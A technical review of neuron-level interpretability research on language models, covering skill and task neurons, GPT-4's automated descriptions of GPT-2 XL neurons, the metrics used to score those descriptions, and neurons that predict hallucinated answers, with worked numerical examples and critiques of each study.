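A neuron that encodes positive sentiment should still predict it when a review is altered without changing its meaning. In *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) tested this with AdvGLUE, a set of examples that people and programs had altered with typos, synonyms or distracting sentences to fool models. They repeated the 2022 method on RoBERTa and on the encoder of T5, a transformer with separate parts for reading and writing.

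Both models had highly predictive neurons on ordinary text. Ackermann and Ohmer set between 1% and 15% of neurons to zero instead of adding noise, and again, suppressing the most predictive neurons reduced accuracy more than suppressing random ones. On the altered text, however, accuracy fell sharply. On QNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 90.4% to 45.1% and T5's from 92.4% to 60.1%.

In T5, neuron rankings on ordinary and altered versions of a task had a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.84. In RoBERTa, the correlation was between -0.01 and 0.07, so the neurons that predicted the label best on ordinary text were not especially good at predicting it on altered text. Setting them to zero hurt performance on altered text no more than setting random neurons to zero, and sometimes less. T5 has many neurons that are almost always inactive, which inflates its correlations, but the gap between the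 models remained after Ackermann and Ohmer adjusted for that.

They suggest that models resist such attacks better when the same skill neurons stay in use. This is plausible, but the comparison involves only two models, and the attacks in AdvGLUE were designed against BERT and RoBERTa. Whatever the cause, the RoBERTa result limits the claim about what the neurons detect to text that nobody has tampered with.

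Ackermann and Ohmer also found that almost every neuron predicted the adversarial labels better than the model did, and concluded that some predictive neurons may not affect the model's answers. Small test sets could produce the same pattern by chance. With 100 examples and 100 prompt tokens, a neuron making random predictions would be about 64% accurate at its best token, which is higher than either model's accuracy.

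### From knowledge neurons to task neurons

Research on larger models has mostly ranked neurons by how much they contribute to the right answer rather than by how well they predict a label. The forerunner of this work is the knowledge-neuron method, which Damai Dai and colleagues developed shortly before the skill-neuron paper to find where a model stores facts such as the capital of France. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as the template for much later work, which scores every neuron, selects those with the highest scores, and then suppresses or amplifies them to check the selection.

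The scores are integrated gradients. For a neuron with activation w, one raises the activation from 0 to w in m equal steps, measures at each step how fast the probability F of the right answer is changing, and computes

(w/m) · Σ ∂F/∂w

where the sum runs over the m steps. Suppose that raising a neuron from 0 to its normal value of 2 lifts the probability of "France" from 0.30 to 0.50. With enough steps, the score is 0.20. Onami and colleagues used a cheaper version that needs only one step, the gradient at the normal activation multiplied by the activation. This can go wrong. If the whole rise happens between 0 and 1, the gradient at 2 is zero and so is the score.

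Ran Song and colleagues studied this question in large models in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* (2024). *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) also reported finding task-specific neurons, and used them in a fine-tuning method meant to keep a model from losing old abilities as it gains new ones.

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) also looks for neurons that hinder a task. Its method, NeuronLLM, turns each task into four-option questions and asks each question three times with the options shuffled, to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. It scores each neuron by integrated gradients on the probability of the right option compared with the other three. It labels neurons with consistently high scores "good" and those with consistently negative scores "bad". Li and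 colleagues identified 100 of each per task from only five questions. To degrade the model, they set good neurons to zero and doubled bad ones, and to improve it they did the reverse.

The experiments changed at most 100 neurons at a time, about 0.03% of those in LLaMA 2 7B. Changing neurons chosen by NeuronLLM lowered that model's accuracy by 51.4% of its original value or raised it by 16.7%, averaged over four tasks. The changes were 12.8% and 6.0% for neurons chosen by the knowledge-neuron method, and changing random neurons had almost no effect. NeuronLLM had a smaller effect in the 13-billion-parameter version, at 33.0% and 9.2%.

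Li and colleagues also report that changing both kinds of neuron works better than changing one kind. But they tried mixtures from all good to all bad and reported the best, which can hardly be worse than either extreme. The results for bad neurons alone are more convincing. Intervening on these cut LLaMA 2 7B's accuracy by 44.6% and raised it by 10.8%, so some neurons do seem to reduce performance.

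It is less clear what these neurons represent. A skill neuron for sentiment separates positive reviews from negative ones, but a good neuron in NeuronLLM only has to make the right answer more likely. It might detect praise, or it might help the model match an answer to its letter. Li and colleagues found that 100 neurons shared between tasks could cut LLaMA 2 7B's average accuracy by 38.5%, most of the effect they got from neurons chosen for each task. They attribute this to general abilities, and an obvious candidate is the ability to handle the multiple-choice format that all four tasks share. They also found that boosting performance on commonsense questions could worsen performance on sentiment, and vice versa, so the same neuron can be good for one task and bad for another.

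### How far tasks share neurons

Onami and colleagues examined the sharing directly in seven open models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They tested the models on three legal exams, mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. For each task, they set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero, counting some units inside attention as neurons too. Accuracy on the task usually fell to nearly zero. For example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 80.1% to 0.8%, but only to 74.9% when they zeroed the same number of random neurons.

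These drops are too large to be explained by lost knowledge alone. The physical common sense test has two options per question, so random guessing would get about half right, yet Qwen3-8B got none right, evidently because it had stopped giving usable answers. Some baselines are also strange. Silencing random neurons raised the same model's score on a Swiss law exam from 14.2% to 43.6%, which suggests that the scores partly measure whether answers are in the expected format.

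In several models, silencing the neurons for one task ruined performance on nearly all the other tasks. Onami and colleagues then removed the neurons that appeared in the lists for all seven tasks. These were 2,055 of 5,570 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and only 316 of 5,529 in Qwen3-8B. In every model, silencing the remaining neurons damaged mainly the task they came from. So a fairly small group of general-purpose neurons can make thousands of others look less specific than they are. In most of the models, the three legal exams shared relatively many neurons, even though the exams come from different countries.

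In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5 specialized for mathematics or code. They compared neurons' average activations on mathematics or programming prompts with those on reading questions and small talk, then permanently deleted selected neurons. Deleting the 10% most specific to the task destroyed performance on it, while answers to the other prompts remained relatively stable. Deleting the 35% least specific lowered the larger mathematics model's score from 94.5% to 57.9%. But the smallest code model's score fell from 62.8% to 6.7%, so not every model can do without its "least specific" neurons. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 10% of the neurons is tens of thousands, far more than one per concept.

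The best-controlled of these comparisons is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026). They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning). Each problem came in two slightly different versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two versions, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. Neurons that respond only to the format score zero because their activation is the same on both versions. This addresses the main weakness of the multiple-choice studies.

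Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of neurons for every pair of tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% between domains. Random selections of that size would overlap by 0.1% or less, so even tasks in different domains share more top neurons than chance would predict. The researchers then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with their values from the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The drop within a domain was largest for formal reasoning (32.0 points, against 3.0 in other domains) and smallest for social reasoning (7.9 against 2.0).

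Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the overlap might reflect topics rather than skills. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which handles words about people and objects but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons showed only the broad split between language and everything else. In the larger models, similarity in the prompts' meaning also didn't fully explain the overlap.

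This is good evidence that groups of neurons are specific to kinds of task and that the models depend on them. It does not support the existence of concept neurons like the 2017 unit, because the groups are large, most of the top neurons for one task are missing from the list for a related task, and the method does not identify what any single neuron responds to.

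## GPT-4's descriptions of every neuron in GPT-2 XL

The studies of skill neurons began with a task and looked for neurons that matter for it. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI began with the neurons instead. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they used GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had released in 2019. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, or 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. GPT-4 and GPT-2 XL are now long out of date, but researchers still use versions of the procedure and still disagree about how to tell whether a description is right.

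### How GPT-4 wrote and scored the descriptions

*Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes how Bills and colleagues generated and scored the descriptions. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the 20 texts with the highest activations, along with the activation at each token, and asked what the neuron responds to. They then gave GPT-4 only that description and asked it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some evaluation texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated.

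Suppose a neuron's activations on the five tokens of "Forty dollars for a burger" are 6, 9, 0, 0 and 2, and GPT-4 predicts 5, 10, 0, 0 and 0 from the description "amounts of money". The correlation between the activations and the predictions is 0.97. Halving every prediction wouldn't change it, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Bills and colleagues also defined a score based on intervention. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved from their normal values. The score is

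1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

where D(predicted) is the size of that shift and D(average) is the shift when the neuron's average activation replaces the real ones. A score of 1 means that the predictions can stand in for the neuron without changing the output. This is expensive to compute, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers and much lower for larger models. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those that people wrote.

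A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may be polysemantic, it may respond to something people have no word for, or GPT-4 may have described it badly or made poor predictions from a good description. To see how much the choice of neurons mattered, Bills and colleagues started from random directions, meaning weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the score. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The comparison favors the directions because they were optimized for this score, but it shows that GPT-4 could describe some directions in that layer and predict their activations quite well.

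### Precision, coverage and F1

Correlation with GPT-4's predictions doesn't separate errors in the description from errors in the predictions. Another method is to label each text by whether it fits the description, then count how many texts of each kind activate the neuron. For example, 500 of 10,000 passages might contain the concept in a neuron's description, and the neuron might activate on 300 passages, 270 of which contain it.

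| | Contains the concept | Does not contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activates | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Neuron does not activate | 230 | 9,470 | 9,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is 270/300, or 0.90, and coverage is 270/500, or 0.54. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage) = 0.675

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so it stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.01, F1 is 0.02.

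Researchers use "precision" and "recall" in opposite ways, so readers who compare papers need to check which definitions each paper uses. If a paper treats the neuron as a detector for the concept, the neuron's precision is 0.90 and its recall (called coverage here) is 0.54. If a paper treats the description as a prediction of when the neuron will activate, the description's precision is 0.54, because it is right for 270 of the 500 passages it picks out, and its recall is 0.90. F1 is the same either way.

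### What the strongest activations hide

Someone who reads only the 20 passages with the highest activations will probably find the concept in all of them and conclude that the description is perfect. Even a longer list of activating passages would leave out the 230 that contain the concept but don't activate the neuron. The top 20 may also leave out the 30 passages that activate the neuron without containing the concept, if their activations are moderate.

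The correlation score can also fail to reflect low coverage when researchers compute it on a small, selected sample. Neurons tend to activate rarely, so a few random texts may contain no activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on five texts with top activations and five random ones. In the example, 2.3% of passages contain the concept without activating the neuron, so the chance that at least one of five random passages is such a passage is 1 − 0.977⁵, or 11%. In the other 89% of cases, nothing in the sample shows the low coverage.

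EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. But if the strongest activations make up much of the sample used for scoring, nearly every "stop" in it will follow "don't" or "won't", and predictions based on the broad description will still correlate well with the real activations.

### A second look at the best descriptions

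In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 descriptions drawn at random from the approximately 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. Those 1,700 were roughly the top 0.6% of all the descriptions.

To measure coverage, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each. To measure precision, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activate the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fit the description. They checked the results by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the rest.

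Average coverage was 0.64, average precision 0.50 and average F1 0.56. (Huang and colleagues treat the description as the prediction, so their paper calls 0.64 the precision and 0.50 the recall.) Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's descriptions do contain information about their neurons. But about half of the text that activated these high-scoring neurons didn't fit the description. Among the 300 neurons, F1 and the original score had a correlation of -0.1, so a higher score didn't indicate a better description. However, all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, so the score may still be useful over its full range.

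GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes", but the neuron activated about as strongly when Huang and colleagues replaced each adjective with its opposite, as in "a major turning point", so the description evidently covered only half of the range of changes it responds to. GPT-4 described another neuron as responding to days of the week, but it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to activate on days that didn't follow "on". Most of the unexpected activations, though, were on text that had no clear relation to the description but shared a theme of its own, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

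The exact figures depend on some debatable choices. Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, a low threshold, so some of the errors may be weak activations that hardly matter. Rare examples of a concept also count as much as common ones in GPT-3.5's list. Many descriptions are vague, and more than 30% of those in the full dataset contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether mozzarella counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for describing neurons.

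They also tested whether combining several neurons with similar descriptions improves results, by training a linear probe on them. With one neuron, F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for a random neuron from the same layer. With 16 neurons it was 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69. This is weak support for a localization claim, since the random neurons contain nearly as much information about the concept.

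### Swapping activations between sentences

Huang and colleagues also tested the causal claim with interchange interventions, in which the model processes one input while some neurons are set to the values they had on another. For example, if a set of neurons encodes the year, copying their values from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" into the prompt "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001 instead of 2024.

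They chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names, that together account for about 27% of the descriptions. For each concept, they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense, and tested 256 pairs of inputs per task. They ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept and intervened on the top 1%, then the top 6%, and so on up to 100%. For comparison, they also ranked neurons at random and by how closely their activations followed the concept on the test inputs.

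Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random ones on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random ones but much worse than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely, around 1,300 neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

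This is strong evidence against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence against the descriptions themselves, because GPT-4 described only which inputs activate a neuron. OpenAI had warned that this leaves out the neuron's effect on later processing. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that a capital letter is coming, or might count sentences. Redundancy also makes a null result likely for any single neuron, as it did for the sentiment unit. It is a less convincing explanation for groups of neurons, because groups of the same size chosen by their activations did affect the output.

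### Two sanity checks for the scores

By 2025, researchers were scoring descriptions in many ways, often without justifying their choice. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that evaluations from 19 studies all compare a neuron's activations with labels for whether the concept is present, and differ mainly in the formula they use. The researchers called this framework NeuronEval and used it to compare 18 scores.

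Two sanity checks test whether a scoring method gives a lower score when the labels get worse, as a good one should. The Missing Labels test removes a random half of the concept's labels, which mimics a description that is too narrow, such as "black cats" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The Extra Labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, which mimics a description that is too broad, such as "animals".

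In the example above, removing half of the 500 labels leaves 250, of which about 135 are on activating passages. Doubling the original 500 gives 1,000, of which about 272 are on activating passages, because very few of the 500 new labels land on the 30 activating passages that had none. The table gives the resulting scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages with a label and the share of other passages without one.

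| Score | Original labels | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Coverage | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.272 |
| F1 | 0.675 | 0.491 | 0.418 |
| Accuracy | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.924 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.938 | 0.719 | 0.915 |
| Correlation | 0.686 | 0.479 | 0.472 |

Precision doesn't fall when the number of labels doubles, so it can't be used to detect descriptions that are too broad. This is a serious problem for the common practice of showing people a neuron's top inputs and asking whether they fit the description, because this measures only precision. Coverage misses descriptions that are too narrow, since it doesn't fall when half the labels are removed.

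Accuracy hardly changes in the Missing Labels test because removing labels creates 135 errors but fixes 115. For a concept and a neuron ten times as rare, accuracy would drop by about 0.0002, which is too small to count under Oikarinen and colleagues' rule. They required a score to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the neurons tested. They ran the tests on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

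Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), and intersection over union, which is the number of passages with both the concept and an activation divided by the number with either. Results for two others were inconclusive, and the remaining eleven failed at least one test. The difference between a neuron's average activation with and without the concept, which is the simplest way to search for concept neurons, was among those that failed. In the Missing Labels test, this difference fell for only 60% of the real neurons.

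Correlation passes the tests only when the sample is representative. When Oikarinen and colleagues took half the sample from the strongest activations, as Bills and colleagues had done, correlation fell in the Extra Labels test for only 60% of real neurons. The worked example shows why. After the labels double, about 7.3% of passages have a label but don't activate the neuron. Five random passages will include none of these about 69% of the time, and then the overly broad description gets the same score as a perfect one. This explains much of the gap between OpenAI's high reported scores and the low F1 that Huang and colleagues found.

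### Why correlation does well

If activations and labels are both yes or no, and both are rare, correlation is approximately

√(precision × coverage)

In the example, this gives √(0.90 × 0.54), or 0.70, close to the exact correlation of 0.69. Correlation therefore falls when either precision or coverage falls, much like F1. The 9,470 passages with neither the concept nor an activation barely affect the correlation, although they account for nearly all of the neuron's 97.4% accuracy.

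Correlation also doesn't need a threshold. F1 treats all activations above its threshold the same, and a threshold that suits one neuron may not suit another. This may be why correlation did better in a further comparison, where Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known concepts, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. They checked how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets close to 0, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and F1 0.81. Correlation on a sample weighted towards the strongest activations reached 0.66.

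These neurons are easier to describe than a typical one in the middle of a language model, so the ranking may not carry over exactly. The bigger practical obstacle is the number of passages that need labelling. If a concept occurs in 5% of passages, labelling 1,000 random passages yields about 50 examples, but if it occurs in one passage in 10,000, the same sample would usually contain none. Researchers oversample the strongest activations to find enough examples, even though this distorts the score.

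### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single short description of a polysemantic neuron is inadequate even if it scores perfectly. If it names only one of the neuron's concepts, it will have low precision, because the neuron also activates on the others. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead produces several descriptions through a chain of prompts to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4o writes a long draft from the texts with the highest activations and splits it into separate conditions, such as "activates on the plus symbol". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and GPT-4o revises one description per group for up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o proposes eight versions, and *NeuronScope* keeps the one with the highest correlation score.

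Liu and colleagues applied this method to 200 neurons in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models. Revision raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.464 to 0.516 in Llama's layer 20.

These counts probably don't measure polysemanticity. One Llama neuron received three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and the names of any towns or cities. These are one concept at three levels of generality rather than three unrelated concepts. The algorithm groups phrases that GPT-4o wrote, not the texts that activate the neuron, so a wordier draft could produce more "meanings". Liu and colleagues also chose the neurons that activate most often, which may respond to more things than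 a typical neuron does.

The scores also leave open the main question of whether several descriptions predict activations better than one good description, because the only baseline in the numerical comparison is the same method without revision. The comparison does show that revision helps, but some of the gain may come from picking the best of up to 40 candidates by the same kind of score.

### Meanings tied to ranges of activation

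*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a unit's different meanings may correspond to different ranges of its activation. The paper studied output dimensions of the second-to-last layer of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, not hidden neurons. Its concepts were the classes in standard classification datasets, such as sport and business in AG News. For each class, a dimension's values roughly followed a bell curve, and in many of the highest-ranked dimensions the curves for different classes overlapped only partly.

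The NeuronLens method calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a dimension's values on texts of one class, and assigns that class the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ. To remove the class from the model, it sets the dimension to zero only when the value falls in this range.

Suppose a dimension averages 2.0 on sports stories and 0.5 on business stories, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. The range for sport is 1.0 to 3.0. If both sets of values follow a bell curve, this range contains the values for about 99% of sports stories but only 11% of business stories. Ordinary ablation would set the dimension to zero for every story. But if the business average were 1.5, the range would contain the values for 89% of business stories, and the method would offer little advantage over ordinary ablation.

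The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when Haider and colleagues tried to remove one class, averaged over the classes in each dataset. They intervened on half of the dimensions in GPT-2 and 30% of those in Llama. They used a version of DBpedia with 14 topics.

| Model and dataset | Target class, full ablation | Target class, range only | Other classes, full ablation | Other classes, range only |
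|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AG News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

The method removes the target class about as well as full ablation and does less damage to the others. In Llama the damage is still severe, so the ranges are far from specific to one class. For one of the four AG News classes in GPT-2, ranges did more damage than full ablation, lowering accuracy on the other three classes by 8.0 points rather than 2.4.

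The method may also do less damage partly because it is a gentler intervention, leaving many values unchanged on texts from other classes. A fairer control would set as many values to zero using ranges unrelated to the class. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Haider and colleagues describe the distributions for different concepts as having "minimal overlap". This is too strong, because their own plots include a highly ranked GPT-2 dimension on which all four news topics overlap completely.

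It is also uncertain whether this is polysemanticity. BERT and GPT-2 had been fine-tuned on these same classes, and the layer is close to the output, so a dimension with low values for business and high values for sport may simply be a scale that helps to separate them. Such a scale is quite different from a neuron that responds to both sarcasm and late deliveries, and it remains unclear whether such unrelated concepts occupy separate ranges.

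### Testing descriptions on newly generated inputs

Another way to test a description is to generate inputs that fit it and see whether they activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 for their coverage figure. Two studies from 2026 make it a central test, one with language models and one with image models.

The language study is by Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, who examined Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Their method, ROTATE, splits a neuron into parts using only its weights. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores gives a number for every token in the vocabulary. If a few related tokens have extreme numbers and the rest are near zero, the neuron probably has one clear meaning. Kurtosis, a statistic that is high for distributions with a few extreme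 values, measures this. ROTATE searches for a vector v that has high kurtosis but stays close to the neuron's own vector w, by minimizing

−λ·log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. It then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. A language model describes each resulting part from its top tokens and the texts that match it best.

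For each description, a language model wrote 40 texts that fit it and 40 that didn't. A description passed if the neuron's average activation was significantly higher on the matching texts. The pass rates were 71% and 58% in the two Llama layers tested, and 46% and 47% in the two Gemma layers. Descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features passed 33% to 49% of the time.

This test is fairly lenient. The random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time, although the significance threshold was 5%. The test also compares average activations, the kind of score that failed the Missing Labels test, so a description can pass easily even if it covers only a small part of what activates the neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues partly compensate for this with a test on real text. For each passage that strongly activated a neuron, they had another model pick the neuron's description from five candidates.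 The model was right 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

They also combined the descriptions of a neuron's parts into longer ones, and compared these with descriptions that the research organisation Transluce wrote from top activations. A language model judged which better explained a given activation in Llama. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the new descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons. This fits the earlier point that the strongest activations give an incomplete picture. But the judge was given only texts that activate the neuron, so the comparison didn't penalize descriptions for being too broad.

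The image study, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tests a neuron's proposed concept with a method called SIEVE. It uses an image generator to draw pictures of the concept, then measures how many push the neuron's activation into the top 1% of its usual values. Of two candidate concepts for one neuron in an image classifier, "curly dense coat" activated it in 98% of generated pictures and "small round beards" in only 26%, so SIEVE would reject the second. The study did not test language models.

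In another classifier, ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 45% to 58% for earlier methods. This comparison isn't fair, because Ji and colleagues drop every concept below the initial average and then recalculate the average. Without this verification step the figure was 73%, and even that was calculated after discarding neurons that lack a clear preference. The activation rate is also a measure of coverage, so "curly dense coat" would score highly even if the neuron responded to every kind of fur.

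Oikarinen and colleagues explain why generated inputs alone can't show whether a description fits a neuron. Inputs generated from a description are known to contain its concept, but researchers usually take the comparison inputs from elsewhere without checking them, so some of those contain it too. This leaves the labels incomplete, and the scores that still work with incomplete labels are the ones that fail the Missing Labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measuring coverage on generated inputs and precision on real inputs that activate the neuron, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL.

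## Neurons that predict hallucinated answers

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether its answer to a factual question is a hallucination. They found these neurons by sparse probing, or training a linear probe that can use only a few neurons. They let an L1 penalty determine the number of neurons, whereas *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* sets it in advance. Researchers had already been ranking neurons by probe weights for years, and others had objected to the practice.

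### Ranking neurons by probe weights

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues studied recurrent networks that translated text or predicted the next word. They trained a probe to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. They regularized the probe with an elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties, because L1 alone tends to keep only one of several correlated neurons.

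To test the ranking, they gave the trained probe a tenth of the neurons and set the rest to zero. For English parts of speech in a translation model, accuracy was 93.5% with all neurons, 69.8% with the top tenth and 15.8% with the bottom tenth. But when they trained a new probe on each tenth, accuracy was 89.1% with the top tenth and 80.6% with the bottom tenth. So the ranking identified the neurons that the original probe relied on, but the neurons it ranked last contained much of the same information.

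Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raised two objections. One is that researchers usually test a ranking with the probe that produced it, so a good probe can hide a bad ranking. They swapped rankings between two kinds of probe for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In about half of the combinations, one probe could do better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own. (They studied output dimensions, not hidden neurons, but the objection applies to both.)

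Their other objection is that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, they shifted the top-ranked dimensions towards values typical of another grammatical form and checked whether the output changed only in that respect, for example from "makes" to "made". Ranking dimensions by the difference in their average values was usually worse than the probe-based rankings at classification, but usually the best at changing the output.

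The kind of intervention also mattered, because setting dimensions to zero can miss a role that shifting their values reveals. Shifting 50 dimensions in an early layer led the model to predict the right Spanish word with the wrong gender, as intended, in 37% of cases. Setting the same dimensions to zero did so in 0% of cases.

### How Gao and colleagues selected the neurons

Gao and colleagues started from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining to answer. This removed questions that the model might get right or wrong by luck. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that state the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris", because the other words are weak evidence of whether the model has learned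 the fact.

For each neuron at each token, they calculated a measure called CETT, which compares the neuron's contribution with the output of its whole layer:

CETT = |a| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Here a is the neuron's activation, v is its row of V (the vector it adds to the output), h is the output of the feed-forward network at that token, and the double bars mean vector length. If a neuron's activation is 3, its row has length 0.4 and the output has length 24, its CETT is 3 × 0.4 / 24 = 0.05. CETT is only loosely a share of the output. Contributions that point in different directions partly cancel, so the values for a layer normally add up to more than 1.

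Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens, so each response gave two training examples. They trained the probe to output 1 for the answer tokens of a wrong answer, and 0 for the answer tokens of a right answer or for the other tokens of any response. (The paper's formula swaps right and wrong answers, but its text makes the intended labels clear.) Including the other tokens makes the probe less likely to select neurons that contribute throughout a response. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

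They chose the strength of the L1 penalty to maximize the sum of the probe's accuracy on new examples and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. So they selected the neurons partly because suppressing them did little harm to the model's answers.

### Accuracy in six models

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a probe on the H-Neurons, then of a probe on the same number of random neurons. Gao and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA. Natural Questions also contains general-knowledge questions, BioASQ contains biomedical ones, and the last set contains questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name.

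| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 neurons | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
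| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The H-Neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. On TriviaQA, they averaged 78.8%, compared with 62.4% for random neurons. The sets are also small, and in Llama 3.1 8B they make up two of every 100,000 neurons, or about nine in the whole model.

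The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on invented entities, where accuracy was 43.1% with the H-Neurons and 50.6% with random neurons. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that H-Neurons beat random neurons in every model and setting, and they don't explain the failure. The larger Llama model reached 96.7% on the same questions, so the problem doesn't affect every Llama model.

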